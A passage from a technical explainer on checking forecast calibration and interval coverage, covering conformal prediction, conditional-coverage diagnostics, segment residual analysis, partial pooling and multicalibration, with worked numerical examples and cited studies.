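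Scores that average over many levels, such as the WIS, penalize incorrect interval widths even less. Halving the correct width raises model C's 90% interval score by 52%, but raises its average quantile loss by only 6%.

Bracher and colleagues compared forecasts of influenza-like illness in the United States for the 2016/17 season. One week ahead, 80% intervals from a model called KCDE covered 100% of outcomes, while those from SARIMA, a seasonal time-series model, covered 88%. SARIMA's coverage was closer to 80%, but its weighted interval score (WIS), for which lower is better, was 0.35 percentage points, compared with 0.25 for KCDE. The two models' intervals had similar widths, and SARIMA's score was worse because it incurred larger penalties for outcomes outside its intervals.

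Two other models in that competition, both from the FluOutlook group, instead produced distributions that were too narrow and gave too little probability to extreme outcomes. Their central forecasts were fairly accurate, and they still had comparatively good interval scores. But they did exceptionally badly on the logarithmic score, which depends only on the probability a model gave to the actual outcome and heavily penalizes very small probabilities.

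Averages of the WIS also give most weight to series with large outcomes, because the score is in the units of the data. Bracher and colleagues defend this for epidemics, since forecasting 200 deaths when 400 occur is a more serious error than forecasting 2 when 4 occur. However, a model can have a good average score because of its forecasts for large states even if its intervals for small states rarely contain the outcome.

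## Finding the conditions under which coverage fails

Conditional coverage is the probability that an interval contains the outcome, given particular inputs or conditions. For model A it is 96% in the calm regime and 66% in the volatile one. An analyst who already suspects that volatility matters can easily find this difference, but finding such differences is harder when a model has dozens of inputs and nobody knows which affect coverage. Conformal methods can guarantee marginal coverage, but no useful method can guarantee conditional coverage without assumptions about the data, so analysts have to measure it.

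### Split conformal prediction

Split conformal prediction turns any point forecast into an interval with guaranteed marginal coverage. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, describe the procedure for a permitted miss rate of α:

1. Divide the past cases into a training set and a calibration set.
2. Fit the model on the training set only.
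3. Calculate the absolute residual |y − ŷ| for each of the n calibration cases.
4. Find the k-th smallest of these, q, where k is (n + 1)(1 − α) rounded up.
5. For each new case, issue the interval ŷ ± q.

With 99 calibration days and 90% intervals, the 90th smallest absolute residual sets the half-width of the interval. If that residual is 17 admissions, a forecast of 120 gets an interval from 103 to 137.

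The guarantee requires the calibration cases and the new case to be exchangeable. The new absolute residual is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100 among all 100 residuals. The interval contains the outcome if the rank is 90 or lower, which has a 90% probability. In general the probability is k/(n + 1), which is at least 1 − α and, if there are no ties, exceeds it by less than 1/(n + 1). A 90% interval has to be infinite if there are fewer than nine calibration cases, because k is then larger than n.

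Lei, G'Sell and colleagues (2016) emphasise in *Distribution-Free Predictive Inference For Regression* that the coverage guarantee holds for any regression method, even if the method's own assumptions are false. A bad model produces wide intervals rather than low coverage. However, cases used for calibration can't also train the model. Park, Park and Chang (2026) found in *Conformal Prediction and Conditional Coverage for Tabular Foundation Models* that moving cases from training to calibration can make marginal coverage more accurate even though the point forecasts get worse.

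The 90% is an average in two ways. First, it averages over the calibration sets the analyst might have drawn. An unlucky set produces a q that is too small, which makes every later interval too narrow. Vovk (2012) derived the size of this effect in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*. With 99 calibration cases, there is a 95% chance that the intervals' true coverage is at least about 85%. With 1,000 cases, that lower bound rises to 88.4%.

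Second, the guarantee averages over inputs, because step 4 computes a single q from all the residuals. If model A's builder applied split conformal prediction to its point forecasts, q would be about 1.645 and the intervals would be the same as before. Barber and colleagues give a more extreme example, in which a doctor's 95% intervals are wrong for every patient under 25. The guarantee allows this if no more than 5% of patients are under 25.

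Dividing each residual by an estimate of the local spread before step 4, and multiplying q by that estimate in step 5, makes the intervals wider where the estimated spread is larger. This often improves conditional coverage, but the guarantee remains marginal because the estimate may be wrong.

### What no method can guarantee

A stronger guarantee would be 90% coverage at every input, whatever the distribution of the data. Lei and Wasserman (2012) proved in *Distribution Free Prediction Bands* that no method can offer this with useful intervals, and Vovk proved a version of the same result. The result applies to input values that each have zero probability, such as an exact temperature. In Vovk's version, at almost every such value, a method with this guarantee has at least a 90% chance of giving an infinitely long interval.

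The reason is that a finite sample can't rule out a sudden change at an input it doesn't contain. Suppose a model forecasts electricity demand from temperature, and no past day had exactly tomorrow's temperature. Imagine a second world that differs from the real one only within a tiny range around that temperature, where demand could be anywhere between zero and a trillion megawatts. If the range is narrow enough, the past data almost certainly contain no day from it and look the same in both worlds. A method with the guarantee would need an enormous interval in the second world, and because it has the same data in both, it would give the same interval in the real one. The argument works equally well with any number larger than a trillion, so no finite length is enough.

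Barber and colleagues asked whether a weaker guarantee would help. They required 95% coverage in every group that makes up at least 10% of cases, without specifying the groups in advance. Issuing intervals with 99.5% marginal coverage achieves this trivially. Even if all the misses fall in one group with 10% of the cases, that group's miss rate is 0.5%/10% = 5%. Barber and colleagues proved that, for continuous inputs, no method with this guarantee can have a shorter average interval than trivial solutions of this kind. If residuals are normal with a constant spread, the intervals must be 43% wider than ordinary 95% intervals.

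These theorems still leave several options:

- **Repeated inputs.** The impossibility result doesn't apply to an input value that recurs, such as a day of the week. A method can calibrate on past cases with the same value.
- **Groups chosen in advance.** Vovk showed that calibrating separately within each category guarantees coverage in each one, and Lei and Wasserman did the same for inputs divided into small regions. Each group needs its own calibration cases, and coverage can still vary within a group.
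- **Simple overlapping groups.** Barber and colleagues find q for every sufficiently large group and give each case the largest q of the groups it belongs to. The intervals can stay reasonably narrow if the collection of groups is simple relative to the amount of data, such as groups of patients with similar values of a few inputs.
- **Assumptions about the data.** If the distribution of outcomes changes smoothly with the inputs, Lei and Wasserman's method approaches the right conditional coverage as the sample grows.

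*PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors* (2026) describes another option, which requires coverage errors to average zero when weighted by chosen functions of the inputs. A function that equals 1 inside a group and 0 outside it gives ordinary group coverage.

A particular model can still have the right coverage everywhere, but the theorems show that nobody can guarantee this from a finite sample without further assumptions. Similarly, diagnostics can find conditions in which coverage fails, but they can't rule out a failure confined to a small enough range of inputs.

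### Coverage gap and worst-slab coverage

The group coverage gap is the average absolute difference between coverage and the nominal level across a set of groups. If C_g is the coverage in group g and there are G groups, then

coverage gap = (1/G) × Σ |C_g − (1 − α)|

A weighted version counts each group in proportion to its size. When there are no natural groups, analysts often use a clustering algorithm to group cases with similar inputs.

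The measured gap can be too high or too low. With few cases per group, chance raises it, just as it raises the expected calibration error. If intervals have exactly 90% coverage everywhere and each group has 20 cases, the expected gap is about 5 percentage points. Larger groups reduce this noise but are more likely to mix cases with high and low coverage, whose errors cancel, which lowers the gap. Mixing gets worse with many inputs. If only one of eight inputs affects coverage, clusters based on all eight will usually contain a wide range of values of that input.

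Analysts can search for a group with low coverage by computing worst-slab coverage, which Cauchois, Gupta and Duchi proposed in 2021. A slab is the set of cases for which a weighted sum of the inputs lies between two limits. The analyst tries many random sets of weights and many limits, discards slabs that contain less than a set share of the cases, such as 10%, and reports the lowest coverage among the rest.

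This minimum is biased downwards, because the search favours slabs in which chance produced extra misses. If true coverage is 90% in each of 100 separate groups of 150 cases, the lowest observed coverage will typically be about 83%. Slabs overlap, but a search can include far more than 100 of them, and extra inputs provide more directions to search. In *Conditional Coverage Diagnostics for Conformal Prediction*, Braun, Holzmüller and colleagues (2026) simulated misses that were unrelated to the inputs and found that worst-slab coverage fell as they added inputs. Choosing the slab on half of the data and measuring its coverage on the other half would remove this bias.

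### Predicting the misses

Braun and colleagues also use separate data for searching and measuring, but they replace clusters and slabs with a classifier, a model that predicts the probability of an event. The event here is that the interval contains the outcome. Their excess-risk method has four steps:

1. For each case, record Z = 1 if the interval contained the outcome and Z = 0 if it didn't.
2. Divide the cases at random into, say, five parts. Train a classifier on four parts to predict Z from the inputs, and use it to predict Z in the fifth.
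3. Repeat this until every case has a prediction from a classifier that didn't train on it.
4. Score these predictions with a proper score, score a constant prediction of the nominal level in the same way, and subtract the classifier's average penalty from the constant's.

If coverage is 90% at every input, 0.9 is the best prediction of Z for every case. A classifier can beat it in expectation only if coverage differs from 90% at some inputs.

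The Brier score shows why. Let p be the true coverage at a given input and h the classifier's prediction. By the algebra that shows the Brier score to be proper, the constant's expected penalty is (0.9 − p)² + p(1 − p) and the classifier's is (h − p)² + p(1 − p). Subtracting and averaging over inputs gives

expected improvement = average of (0.9 − p)² − average of (h − p)²

The first term is the average squared deviation of coverage from 90%, the quantity the analyst wants. The second term is never negative, so the expected improvement is at most the true deviation. A poor classifier therefore makes the estimate too low on average, although chance can still push the estimate from a single sample above the true deviation or below zero.

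For model A, a constant prediction of 0.90 has an expected penalty of 0.0900. A classifier given the regime, predicting 0.96 in one and 0.66 in the other, would have an expected penalty of 0.0756. The improvement of 0.0144 equals 0.8 × 0.06² + 0.2 × 0.24².

Another proper score estimates the average absolute deviation, which is easier to interpret. When the classifier predicts coverage above 90%, each hit adds 0.1 to the score and each miss subtracts 0.9, and the signs are reversed when it predicts coverage below 90%. The expected score per case is |p − 0.9| if the classifier predicts the correct side of 90% and −|p − 0.9| if it doesn't, so the average score is again, in expectation, a lower bound on the average absolute deviation.

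In 1,000 forecasts, model A has 32 misses among 800 calm cases and 68 among 200 volatile ones. A classifier given the regime would gain 768 × 0.1 − 32 × 0.9 = 48 on the calm cases and 68 × 0.9 − 132 × 0.1 = 48 on the volatile ones. The total gain is 96, so the average absolute deviation is 96 / 1,000 = 0.096, or 9.6 percentage points.

The method can report overcoverage and undercoverage separately. For model A, the two absolute deviations are equal, as they must be whenever marginal coverage is exactly right. But undercoverage in the volatile regime accounts for 80% of the total squared deviation, because it is concentrated in fewer cases.

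### A test with eight inputs

Braun and colleagues tested the measures on simulated data with eight inputs, each spread evenly between −1 and 1. Only the first input affects the outcome, which is normal with mean zero and a standard deviation that rises from 0.5 when that input is 0 to 2.5 when it is −1 or 1. Split conformal prediction with 3,000 calibration cases produced 90% intervals of a single width. These contain nearly every outcome when the first input is near 0, but only about two-thirds when it is near −1 or 1. For comparison, the researchers built ideal intervals from the true distribution, with 90% coverage at every input.

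The table shows the results on 1,500 test cases. The true average absolute deviation of the fixed-width intervals was 0.098.

| Measure | Fixed-width intervals | Ideal intervals | Value for perfect coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excess risk, absolute deviation | 0.091 | −0.005 | 0 |
| Excess risk, squared deviation | 0.009 | 0.000 | 0 |
| Group coverage gap | 0.016 | 0.014 | 0 |
| Lowest coverage of any cluster | 0.868 | 0.881 | 0.9 |
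| Worst-slab coverage | 0.740 | 0.790 | 0.9 |

The excess-risk method clearly distinguished the two sets of intervals. With 1,500 cases, the standard error of the absolute estimate is about 0.008, so 0.091 is far from zero and −0.005 is consistent with zero.

The group coverage gap was almost the same for both sets, and chance could explain both values. Even with perfect coverage, six clusters of 250 cases each would have an expected gap of about 0.015. The clusters mixed different values of the first input, which hid nearly all of the real deviation. Even with 5,000 test cases, the gap barely distinguished the two sets.

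Worst-slab coverage was low for the fixed-width intervals, but it was also low, at 0.790, for the ideal ones. An analyst who saw only that figure would conclude that the ideal intervals were failing badly somewhere. This false alarm persisted even with 50,000 cases. Measures of the link between coverage and interval width also failed, because the fixed-width intervals all have the same width.

The simulation is a fairly easy case for a classifier, because coverage changes smoothly with a single input. In a harder version, the outcome's standard deviation tripled in ten narrow bands that together contained a fifth of the cases. With 3,000 test cases, the classifier still located the drops in coverage, but clustering didn't.

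### Choosing a classifier

The true deviation is unknown on real data, but each classifier's expected estimate is a lower bound on it, so a higher average estimate indicates a better classifier. Braun and colleagues compared seven classifiers on eight datasets, using fixed-width conformal intervals and test samples of various sizes. The table gives each classifier's average estimate as a percentage of the highest estimate any classifier reached on the same dataset.

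| Classifier | Absolute deviation | Squared deviation | Seconds per 1,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabICL (pretrained, on a GPU) | 72.7% | 54.0% | 16.0 |
| RealTabPFN (pretrained, on a GPU) | 72.1% | 49.7% | 9.2 |
| CatBoost (boosted trees) | 70.3% | 49.0% | 20.2 |
| LightGBM (boosted trees) | 68.9% | 46.4% | 2.4 |
| Random forest | 67.3% | 36.9% | 4.4 |
| Extremely randomised trees | 66.5% | 30.3% | 3.4 |
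| Clusters | 33.7% | 10.5% | 0.2 |

Each standard classifier recovered about twice as much of the absolute deviation as clustering did. The classifiers differ more on the squared deviation, which requires estimating the probability of coverage accurately, not just whether it is above or below 90%. Braun and colleagues recommend the absolute deviation and LightGBM as defaults, since LightGBM is fast and nearly as good as the best classifier. Analysts should choose the classifier before seeing the results, because trying all seven and reporting the highest estimate would bring back the bias of worst-slab coverage.

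The same paper used the method to compare ways of building intervals. On the bank8FM dataset, fixed-width intervals had an estimated average deviation of 0.098. Scaling the residuals by an estimate of local spread reduced it to 0.014, although the intervals became wider on average. Across 12 datasets, methods designed for conditional coverage generally had the smallest deviations but often produced larger intervals.

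### The Conditional Validity Index

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Prediction Assessment*, also train a classifier to predict whether each interval will contain the outcome. They then adjust its probabilities with isotonic regression and calculate

Conditional Validity Index = average of |h − (1 − α)|

The index is the average deviation from target coverage according to the classifier's own predictions. The excess-risk method uses the predictions only to decide whether coverage is above or below the target, then counts actual hits and misses on held-out cases. The two methods can therefore disagree when the classifier is wrong. If coverage is 90% everywhere but the predictions vary between 87% and 93% because of noise, the index will be positive, while the expected excess risk is zero. The index can also be too low, since a classifier that predicted 90% for every case would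 give model A an index of zero.

The index therefore isn't a lower bound, even in expectation. Zhou and colleagues prove that it approaches the true average deviation as the samples grow, if the classifier's predictions approach the true coverage at every input. They suggest using at least about 800 cases. In one simulation with 50 inputs, the estimated coverage was off by 2.4 percentage points on average. Errors of that size would give perfect intervals an index of about 0.024.

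Noise matters less when ranking methods, because it tends to affect all of them. In four simulated settings, Zhou and colleagues ranked nine ways of building intervals, once by the index and once by their true deviations. The average correlations between the two rankings, weighted toward the top of the ranking, were between 0.78 and 0.90. Logistic regression did much worse as the classifier in a setting where coverage depended on the inputs in a complicated way. On nine real datasets, the predicted coverage closely matched the observed frequencies, with an expected calibration error typically below 0.01. But Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that a classifier that always predicts the overall coverage would pass this check too.

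The classifier's predictions also help show where coverage fails. On hourly bike rentals, fixed-width conformal intervals had marginal coverage close to 90%. But when Zhou and colleagues plotted predicted coverage against hour of the day, it fell well below 90% at peak commuting times, and observed coverage followed broadly the same pattern. This suggested using intervals that widen when demand is hard to predict. Two such methods reduced the problem. The better one, conformalised quantile regression, predicts upper and lower quantiles, then applies a conformal correction to both.

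### Unrecorded conditions and changing samples

A classifier can find only failures that are related to its inputs. If nothing in the data indicates volatility, the expected excess risk for model A is zero. However, the classifier can use inputs that the forecasting model doesn't, such as the previous day's VIX. These inputs should be available when the forecast is issued, which rules out grouping cases by their outcomes. Using one classifier also avoids the false alarms that come from testing dozens of segments separately.

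Neither method can assess recent forecasts whose outcomes are still unknown. Both also assume that the test cases are independent and come from a stable distribution, which is often untrue of forecasts made over time. Suppose a storm causes misses on five successive days. If the analyst splits the days at random, the classifier can learn from three of the stormy days that the date predicts misses, and then predict the other two. The classifier may then beat the constant even if long-run coverage is right under every weather condition. Keeping whole weeks or months together reduces this problem. Training on earlier periods and testing on later ones also shows whether a pattern persists.

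The estimated deviation also depends on the mix of cases. Doubling the share of volatile cases to 40% raises model A's average deviation from 0.096 to 0.132. The conformal guarantee depends on the mix too. If the calibration cases come from a calmer period than the new ones, q will be too small. Adaptive conformal methods try to correct this as outcomes arrive.

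## Average residuals by segment

The mean residual in a segment shows whether the model's point forecasts there are too low or too high on average. Unlike the classifier-based coverage checks, this calculation doesn't need a second model, and it can be used for forecasts of events as well as quantities. The residual of an event forecast is 1 minus the stated probability if the event happened, and 0 minus the stated probability if it didn't, so the mean residual is the observed frequency minus the average stated probability.

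### Building the table

An analyst sorts past forecasts into segments by information available when the model issued them, not by outcome. Each segment gets a table row with the number of forecasts n, the mean residual, the standard deviation s of the residuals, and the standard error of the mean, which is s/√n if the forecasts are independent. In this invented example, a model forecasts daily sales, in thousands of units, for five regions, with a predicted standard deviation of 1.2 for every forecast.

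| Region | Forecasts | Mean residual | Standard deviation | Standard error | Mean ÷ standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | 60 | 0.4 | 1.7 | 0.22 | 1.8 |
| South | 400 | 0.3 | 1.2 | 0.06 | 5.0 |
| East | 400 | 0.0 | 1.2 | 0.06 | 0.0 |
| West | 400 | 0.0 | 2.4 | 0.12 | 0.0 |
| Islands | 8 | 1.5 | 1.7 | 0.60 | 2.5 |

The South has a small but well-established bias. The Islands have a much larger mean residual, but it comes from only eight forecasts. Tax, Haimovich and colleagues (2025) draw the same distinction for calibration errors in *MCGrad*. They treat an error of 0.05 as strong evidence of a fault if it is 20 times the noise level, but say it could be chance if it is only twice that level.

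In the West, the forecasts are right on average, but the residuals are spread twice as widely as the model predicts. If the residuals are normally distributed, the model's 90% intervals there cover only 59% of outcomes. As with model A, the mean residual can't reveal this problem.

The East's forecasts may be biased for some of its shops even though every column looks faultless. Suppose they are 0.6 too low for half of the shops and 0.6 too high for the other half, and the residuals in each half have a standard deviation of 1.04. The mean residual over all shops is then zero, and the overall standard deviation is √(1.04² + 0.6²) ≈ 1.2, as stated. These errors would show up only if the East were split further.

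In the North, the mean residual has a standard error of 1.7/√60 = 0.22, so the 95% interval for the bias runs from about −0.04 to 0.84. The forecasts could be unbiased, or their bias could be twice the estimate. There is stronger evidence that the forecasts understate the spread of the residuals. If the residuals were normal with the stated standard deviation of 1.2, the standard deviation of a sample of 60 would have a standard error of about 0.11, and the observed 1.7 is more than four standard errors above 1.2.

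### Forty segments at once

A table with many rows is likely to contain false alarms. If 40 segments all have unbiased forecasts, about two will fail a 5% test by chance, and the probability that at least one fails is 87% if the segments are independent. The Bonferroni correction divides 5% by the number of tests, so each segment gets a 0.125% test and the threshold rises from 1.96 standard errors to about 3.2. The chance of any false alarm is then at most 5%.

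With 40 segments, the South would still stand out, but the North's mean residual would have to reach 0.71 to count as evidence of bias. If the North's true bias is 0.4, this stricter threshold reduces the chance of detecting it from about 45% to 8%. Finding no residuals beyond the threshold in 40 small segments is therefore weak evidence that all of them are free of bias.

### Partial pooling

A test doesn't tell the analyst how much to correct a forecast. Adding 0.4 to every forecast for the North would treat the whole mean residual as bias, when some of it is probably chance. Partial pooling shrinks each segment's mean towards the overall mean, here taken as zero, and shrinks the noisiest means most. If the true biases are normally distributed around zero with standard deviation τ, the best estimate for a segment is

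estimated bias = mean residual × τ²/(τ² + standard error²)

With τ = 0.2, the shrinkage factor for the North is 0.04/(0.04 + 0.048) = 0.45, which reduces its mean residual from 0.4 to about 0.18. The South's barely changes, from 0.3 to 0.28. The Islands' falls from 1.5 to 0.15, so the region with the largest mean residual has the smallest estimated bias of the three.

Correcting the forecasts without shrinkage can make them less accurate. Among segments like the North, uncorrected forecasts have an average squared bias of τ² = 0.040. Adding the full mean residual replaces that bias with sampling error, whose average square is 0.048. Adding the shrunken estimate instead reduces the average squared bias to 0.022.

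An analyst can estimate τ by subtracting the average squared standard error from the variance of the segment means and taking the square root. If 40 means have a standard deviation of 0.3 and each has a standard error of 0.22, τ is √(0.09 − 0.048), or about 0.2. Shrinking the means this way assumes that nothing distinguishes the segments in advance. If the Islands had just changed their reporting system, shrinking their mean residual by 90% would be a mistake.

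### Multiaccuracy and multicalibration

Segments can overlap, since one forecast can belong to a region, a product line and a season. Correcting the forecasts in one segment therefore changes the residuals in the segments that overlap it. There are two definitions of what it means for forecasts to be correct on all segments at once.

Multiaccuracy requires the mean residual to be close to zero in every segment of a chosen collection. *Multiaccuracy* (Kim, Ghorbani and Zou, 2018) defines it using a collection of functions of the inputs. For every function c in the collection, the average of c × (forecast − outcome) over all cases must be at most a tolerance α. If c is 1 inside a segment and 0 outside it, this average is the segment's mean residual multiplied by its share of cases. An α of 0.01 therefore allows a mean residual of 0.2 in a segment with 5% of the cases. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable)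 Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) avoids this leniency by applying the tolerance to the mean residual within each segment.

Multicalibration, which Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced, is stricter than multiaccuracy. Within each segment, the cases with the same stated probability must also have a mean residual close to zero. Suppose every case in a segment has a 50% chance of the event, and a model states 100% for half of them and 0% for the rest. The mean residual is zero, so the model satisfies multiaccuracy for that segment, but it fails multicalibration badly. The hospital model that gave surgical and medical patients the same 30% risk fails both if the collection includes each type of patient as a segment.

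### The audit-and-correct loop

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues achieve multiaccuracy with a loop that computes each segment's mean residual, adds it to the segment's forecasts if it exceeds the tolerance, and repeats until no mean residual exceeds the tolerance. For multicalibration, the loop does the same for each combination of a segment and a narrow range of forecasts.

In an invented example, a retailer's sales divide equally into four categories, and the collection contains four overlapping segments: online, shop, food and clothing. The table gives the mean residual in each category after each correction.

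| | Online food | Online clothing | Shop food | Shop clothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original forecasts | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 | −0.1 |
| Raise online by 0.2 | 0.1 | −0.1 | 0.1 | −0.1 |
| Raise food by 0.1 | 0 | −0.1 | 0 | −0.1 |
| Lower clothing by 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The original forecasts for clothing were right on average, and the first correction made them 0.1 too high, so the loop has to keep returning to the segments. Correcting a segment with share γ of the cases and mean residual d lowers the mean squared error by γd², which is 0.02 for the first correction above. Squared error can't fall below zero, so the number of corrections is limited. For probabilities that start at 50%, segments with at least 5% of the cases and a tolerance of 0.05, the loop makes at most 2,000 corrections if it uses the exact mean residuals.

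The loop corrects only the segments in the collection. If the four categories had mean residuals of 0.1, −0.1, −0.1 and 0.1, all four segments would have a mean residual of zero and the loop would stop immediately. The loop could remove those errors only if the collection also included segments such as "online food".

### What the guarantee depends on

The loop estimates each mean from a sample, so its guarantee also depends on the amount of data. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove a bound in which the required number of outcomes grows with the logarithm of the number of segments, so going from 100 segments to 10,000 only doubles the requirement. The tolerance and the size of the smallest segment matter much more. Halving the tolerance multiplies the requirement by about 45, and halving the smallest segment multiplies it by 2.8.

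Reusing the same outcomes in every round also risks overfitting, because each correction depends on the results of earlier ones. Kim and colleagues assume a fresh sample for each round in their proof, and warn that the loop will eventually fit noise if the search is flexible enough. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues reuse one sample but add noise to the answers computed from it to limit overfitting.

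The guarantee also assumes that future cases come from the same population as the sample. It can still hold under some changes in the mix of cases. For example, if the mean residual is zero in each of several separate segments, the overall mean stays zero when the segments' shares change. The guarantee can fail if the relationship between inputs and outcomes changes within a segment.

Listing segments becomes impractical when a model has many inputs. Kim and colleagues replace the list with an "auditor", a simple model that predicts the residuals from the inputs. They tested it on a classifier that identified gender from photographs and made errors on 23.1% of women and 0.7% of men. The auditor's inputs did not include gender or race. After seven rounds of correction, the error rate was 11.3% for women and 3.2% for men, and the overall rate fell from 5.4% to 4.1%. The increase for men doesn't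 contradict the paper's "do no harm" theorem, which allows a group's error rate to triple, plus a further margin.

Ye and Li (2026), in *Multicalibration Boosting*, extend the loop to quantiles by replacing the residual with an indicator of whether the outcome fell at or below the predicted quantile, minus the quantile's level. The loop then corrects each segment's coverage instead of its mean. In their simulations, random forests often had lower squared errors than a linear model but larger biases within groups, so overall accuracy is a poor guide to segment bias. A linear regression that includes an indicator for each group has a mean residual of zero in every group on its training data, while a random forest has no such constraint. When Ye and Li left out the group indicators, the linear model's group biases grew.

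They also found that too many corrections increase the overall error. Every correction would reduce squared error if the means were exact, but because they are estimated, later corrections increasingly fit noise.

Tax and colleagues, most of them at Meta, built a multicalibration method for large-scale use. It trains boosted decision trees on the inputs and the model's own prediction, and repeats this until the error on held-out data stops falling. If the first round increases that error, the method returns the original model. In randomised comparisons on 27 of Meta's models, it significantly outperformed Platt scaling on 24. Across more than 120 other models, it improved the logarithmic score for 89% and the expected calibration error for 86%. But corrections aren't always needed. On one dataset in *Discretization-free Multicalibration through Loss Minimization over Tree Ensembles* (2025),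 the uncorrected model already had a low multicalibration error, so corrections could do little to reduce it.

### Measuring the worst group

Comparing these methods requires a measure of multicalibration, and the obvious one, the largest calibration error in any group, mostly measures noise. Guy, Haimovich and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring multi-calibration*, propose a scaled version. For each group, they sort the cases by stated probability and find the range of probabilities over which the residuals add up to the largest total, positive or negative. Dividing by the number of cases in the group gives its calibration error, D, which requires no bins. The measure is the maximum over all groups of

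D × (noise level for all cases)/(noise level for the group)

The noise level is √(Σp(1 − p))/n, the standard error of the mean residual if every stated probability p is right. This is about twice as large for a group with a quarter of the cases, so the same mean residual is about half as many standard errors from zero in that group as it would be over all cases.

Guy and colleagues tested several methods with 1,000 randomly generated groups, some with as few as ten members. The tasks included predicting which households in Orange County, California, had a tablet computer and which donors a charity classed as "star donors". The methods in the first three rows of the table use the same boosted-tree model. The other methods refit a model three times, each time adding the latest predictions to its inputs.

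| Method | Tablet ownership | Star donors |
|---|---|---|
| No recalibration | 0.072 | 0.090 |
| Platt scaling | 0.300 | 0.154 |
| Isotonic regression | 0.039 | 0.015 |
| Refitting with boosted trees | 0.071 | 0.068 |
| Refitting with single decision trees | 0.067 | 0.018 |
| Refitting with logistic regression | 0.130 | 0.037 |

Isotonic regression had the lowest error on both tasks, even though it doesn't use the groups. Much of the error within groups evidently came from the model's overall miscalibration, which a single curve can correct. Platt scaling raised even the overall calibration error for tablet ownership, from 0.04 to 0.26.

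Isotonic regression doesn't remove differences between groups, though. On a larger sample of 134,094 households from all of California, it reduced the overall error from 0.057 to 0.004, about what chance would produce. The worst group's scaled error fell from 0.057 to 0.017, but the largest unscaled error rose from 0.41 to 0.53, which would have suggested that recalibration increased the error. Those largest unscaled errors came from small groups, for which chance alone would give errors of about 0.2.

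### Learning segments from outcomes

An analyst can also let the data define the segments. Modenesi, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?*, group cases that are similar in the ways that matter for predicting the outcome. They call the groups pockets. The audit has five steps:

1. Divide the cases at random into three parts: 40% to fit any models, 30% to learn the pockets and 30% to test them. Cases from the same hospital stay together if hospitals are the independent units.
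2. On the second part, train a random forest, a collection of decision trees, to predict the outcome. Two cases are similar if many trees sort them into the same final branch.
3. Link each case to its most similar cases, and divide the resulting network into closely linked pockets.
4. Freeze the rule that assigns a new case to a pocket.
5. Assign the test cases, then calculate each pocket's mean residual and the difference in mean residual between demographic groups.

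The trees split mainly on inputs that help predict the outcome, so irrelevant inputs have little influence on the pockets. The pockets don't depend on any model's errors, so the same set can be used to compare several models. Because the forest can blur an error that follows one strong predictor, Modenesi and colleagues add a second set of pockets. They weight each input by its coefficient in a linear or logistic regression, then cluster the cases. The combined audit uses both sets and allots half of the permitted false-alarm rate to each.

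The confidence intervals hold jointly for all pockets in a set. A simulation repeatedly perturbs the residuals as if the average error were zero in every pocket, using the same random weight for all cases from one hospital. Each time, it records the largest ratio of a mean to its standard error in any pocket. A high percentile of these maxima replaces the usual multiplier of 1.96. Unlike the Bonferroni correction, this method accounts for correlations between the estimates. An estimate is flagged if its joint interval excludes zero.

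A pocket also needs enough data for a test. In the main applications, it must have at least 100 test cases; for a yes-or-no outcome, the model's predictions must also add up to at least 10 expected events and 10 expected non-events. These counts use predictions instead of actual outcomes so that the outcomes can't influence which pockets qualify.

### Planted errors

In simulations, Modenesi and colleagues added known errors to otherwise perfect predictions and used the F1 score to measure how well each method found the affected cases. The score is 1 if a method flags exactly the affected cases, and falls with each affected case it misses and each unaffected case it flags. The main comparison method learned its groups from the model's residuals. The table shows six of the 15 scenarios in which the error affected everyone in a region of the input space, with errors of 0.2 standard deviations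 of the outcome or 5 percentage points.

| Scenario | Combined audit | Groups learned from residuals | Best other grouping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome depends linearly on the inputs | 0.73 | 0.19 | 0.55 |
| Outcome has a U-shaped relation to one input | 0.56 | 0.18 | 0.10 |
| Opposite errors that cancel overall, linear case | 0.59 | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| Error follows an irrelevant input, numeric outcome | 0.07 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
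| Error follows an irrelevant input, yes-or-no outcome | 0.43 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Error in one tail of a U-shaped input, yes-or-no outcome | 0.28 | 0.69 | 0.28 |

The combined audit beat every alternative in 12 of the 15 scenarios. It lost in the last three shown because of its design. A forest trained on the outcome does not systematically separate cases by an input unrelated to that outcome. If the error is confined to one tail of a U-shaped input, the forest separates that tail only partly. Its pockets mix the affected cases with others, most of which have ordinary values of the input, and this dilutes the error.

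The size of the error also matters. When the error was twice as large, the combined audit beat every alternative in only eight scenarios, and in six others it lost to at least one. In the first scenario, the score for groups learned from residuals rose from 0.19 to 0.56. In the smaller simulations, this method had only 2,400 cases to learn the residuals from, too few to distinguish a slight error from noise. A forest trained on the outcome only has to separate the cases that have the error, without detecting it first. Learning groups from outcomes therefore suits small errors related to risk, while learning them from residuals suits large errors or errors in unexpected places.

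In 17 further scenarios, only one demographic group had the error. In 15 of them, the combined audit beat the strongest alternative, excluding the paper's own single sets of pockets, by 0.17 to 0.35 in F1. It beat the best single grouping of any kind in eight scenarios, lost to it in three and was indistinguishable from it in six.

The false alarm rate was near or below the intended 5% when cases were independent. With 150 units of correlated cases, the audit flagged a mean residual in 9.1% of simulations with no error. The mean residual therefore needs a stricter threshold for hospital data.

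Dominique, Lam and colleagues (2025), in *On the Role of Calibration in Algorithmic Fairness Benchmarking*, used the residual-based approach to audit skin-cancer classifiers. They trained models on one part of the data to predict residuals, then used the other part to test whether any group was miscalibrated. The classifiers often overstated risk and had calibration problems on a new dataset. But the new dataset had too few patients with darker skin to analyze separately, a problem that neither way of forming groups can solve.

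### A gap between demographic groups

Two demographic groups can differ in mean residual because they contain different mixes of patients, or because residuals differ between similar patients in the two groups. Suppose a model's forecasts of illness are 1 too low for all very sick patients and right for everyone else. If half of one group is very sick and only a fifth of the other is, their mean residuals are 0.5 and 0.2, a gap of 0.3, even though equally sick patients have the same residual in both groups. The gap would also be 0.3 if the groups had the same mix of patients but residuals were 0.3 higher in the first group at every level of sickness.

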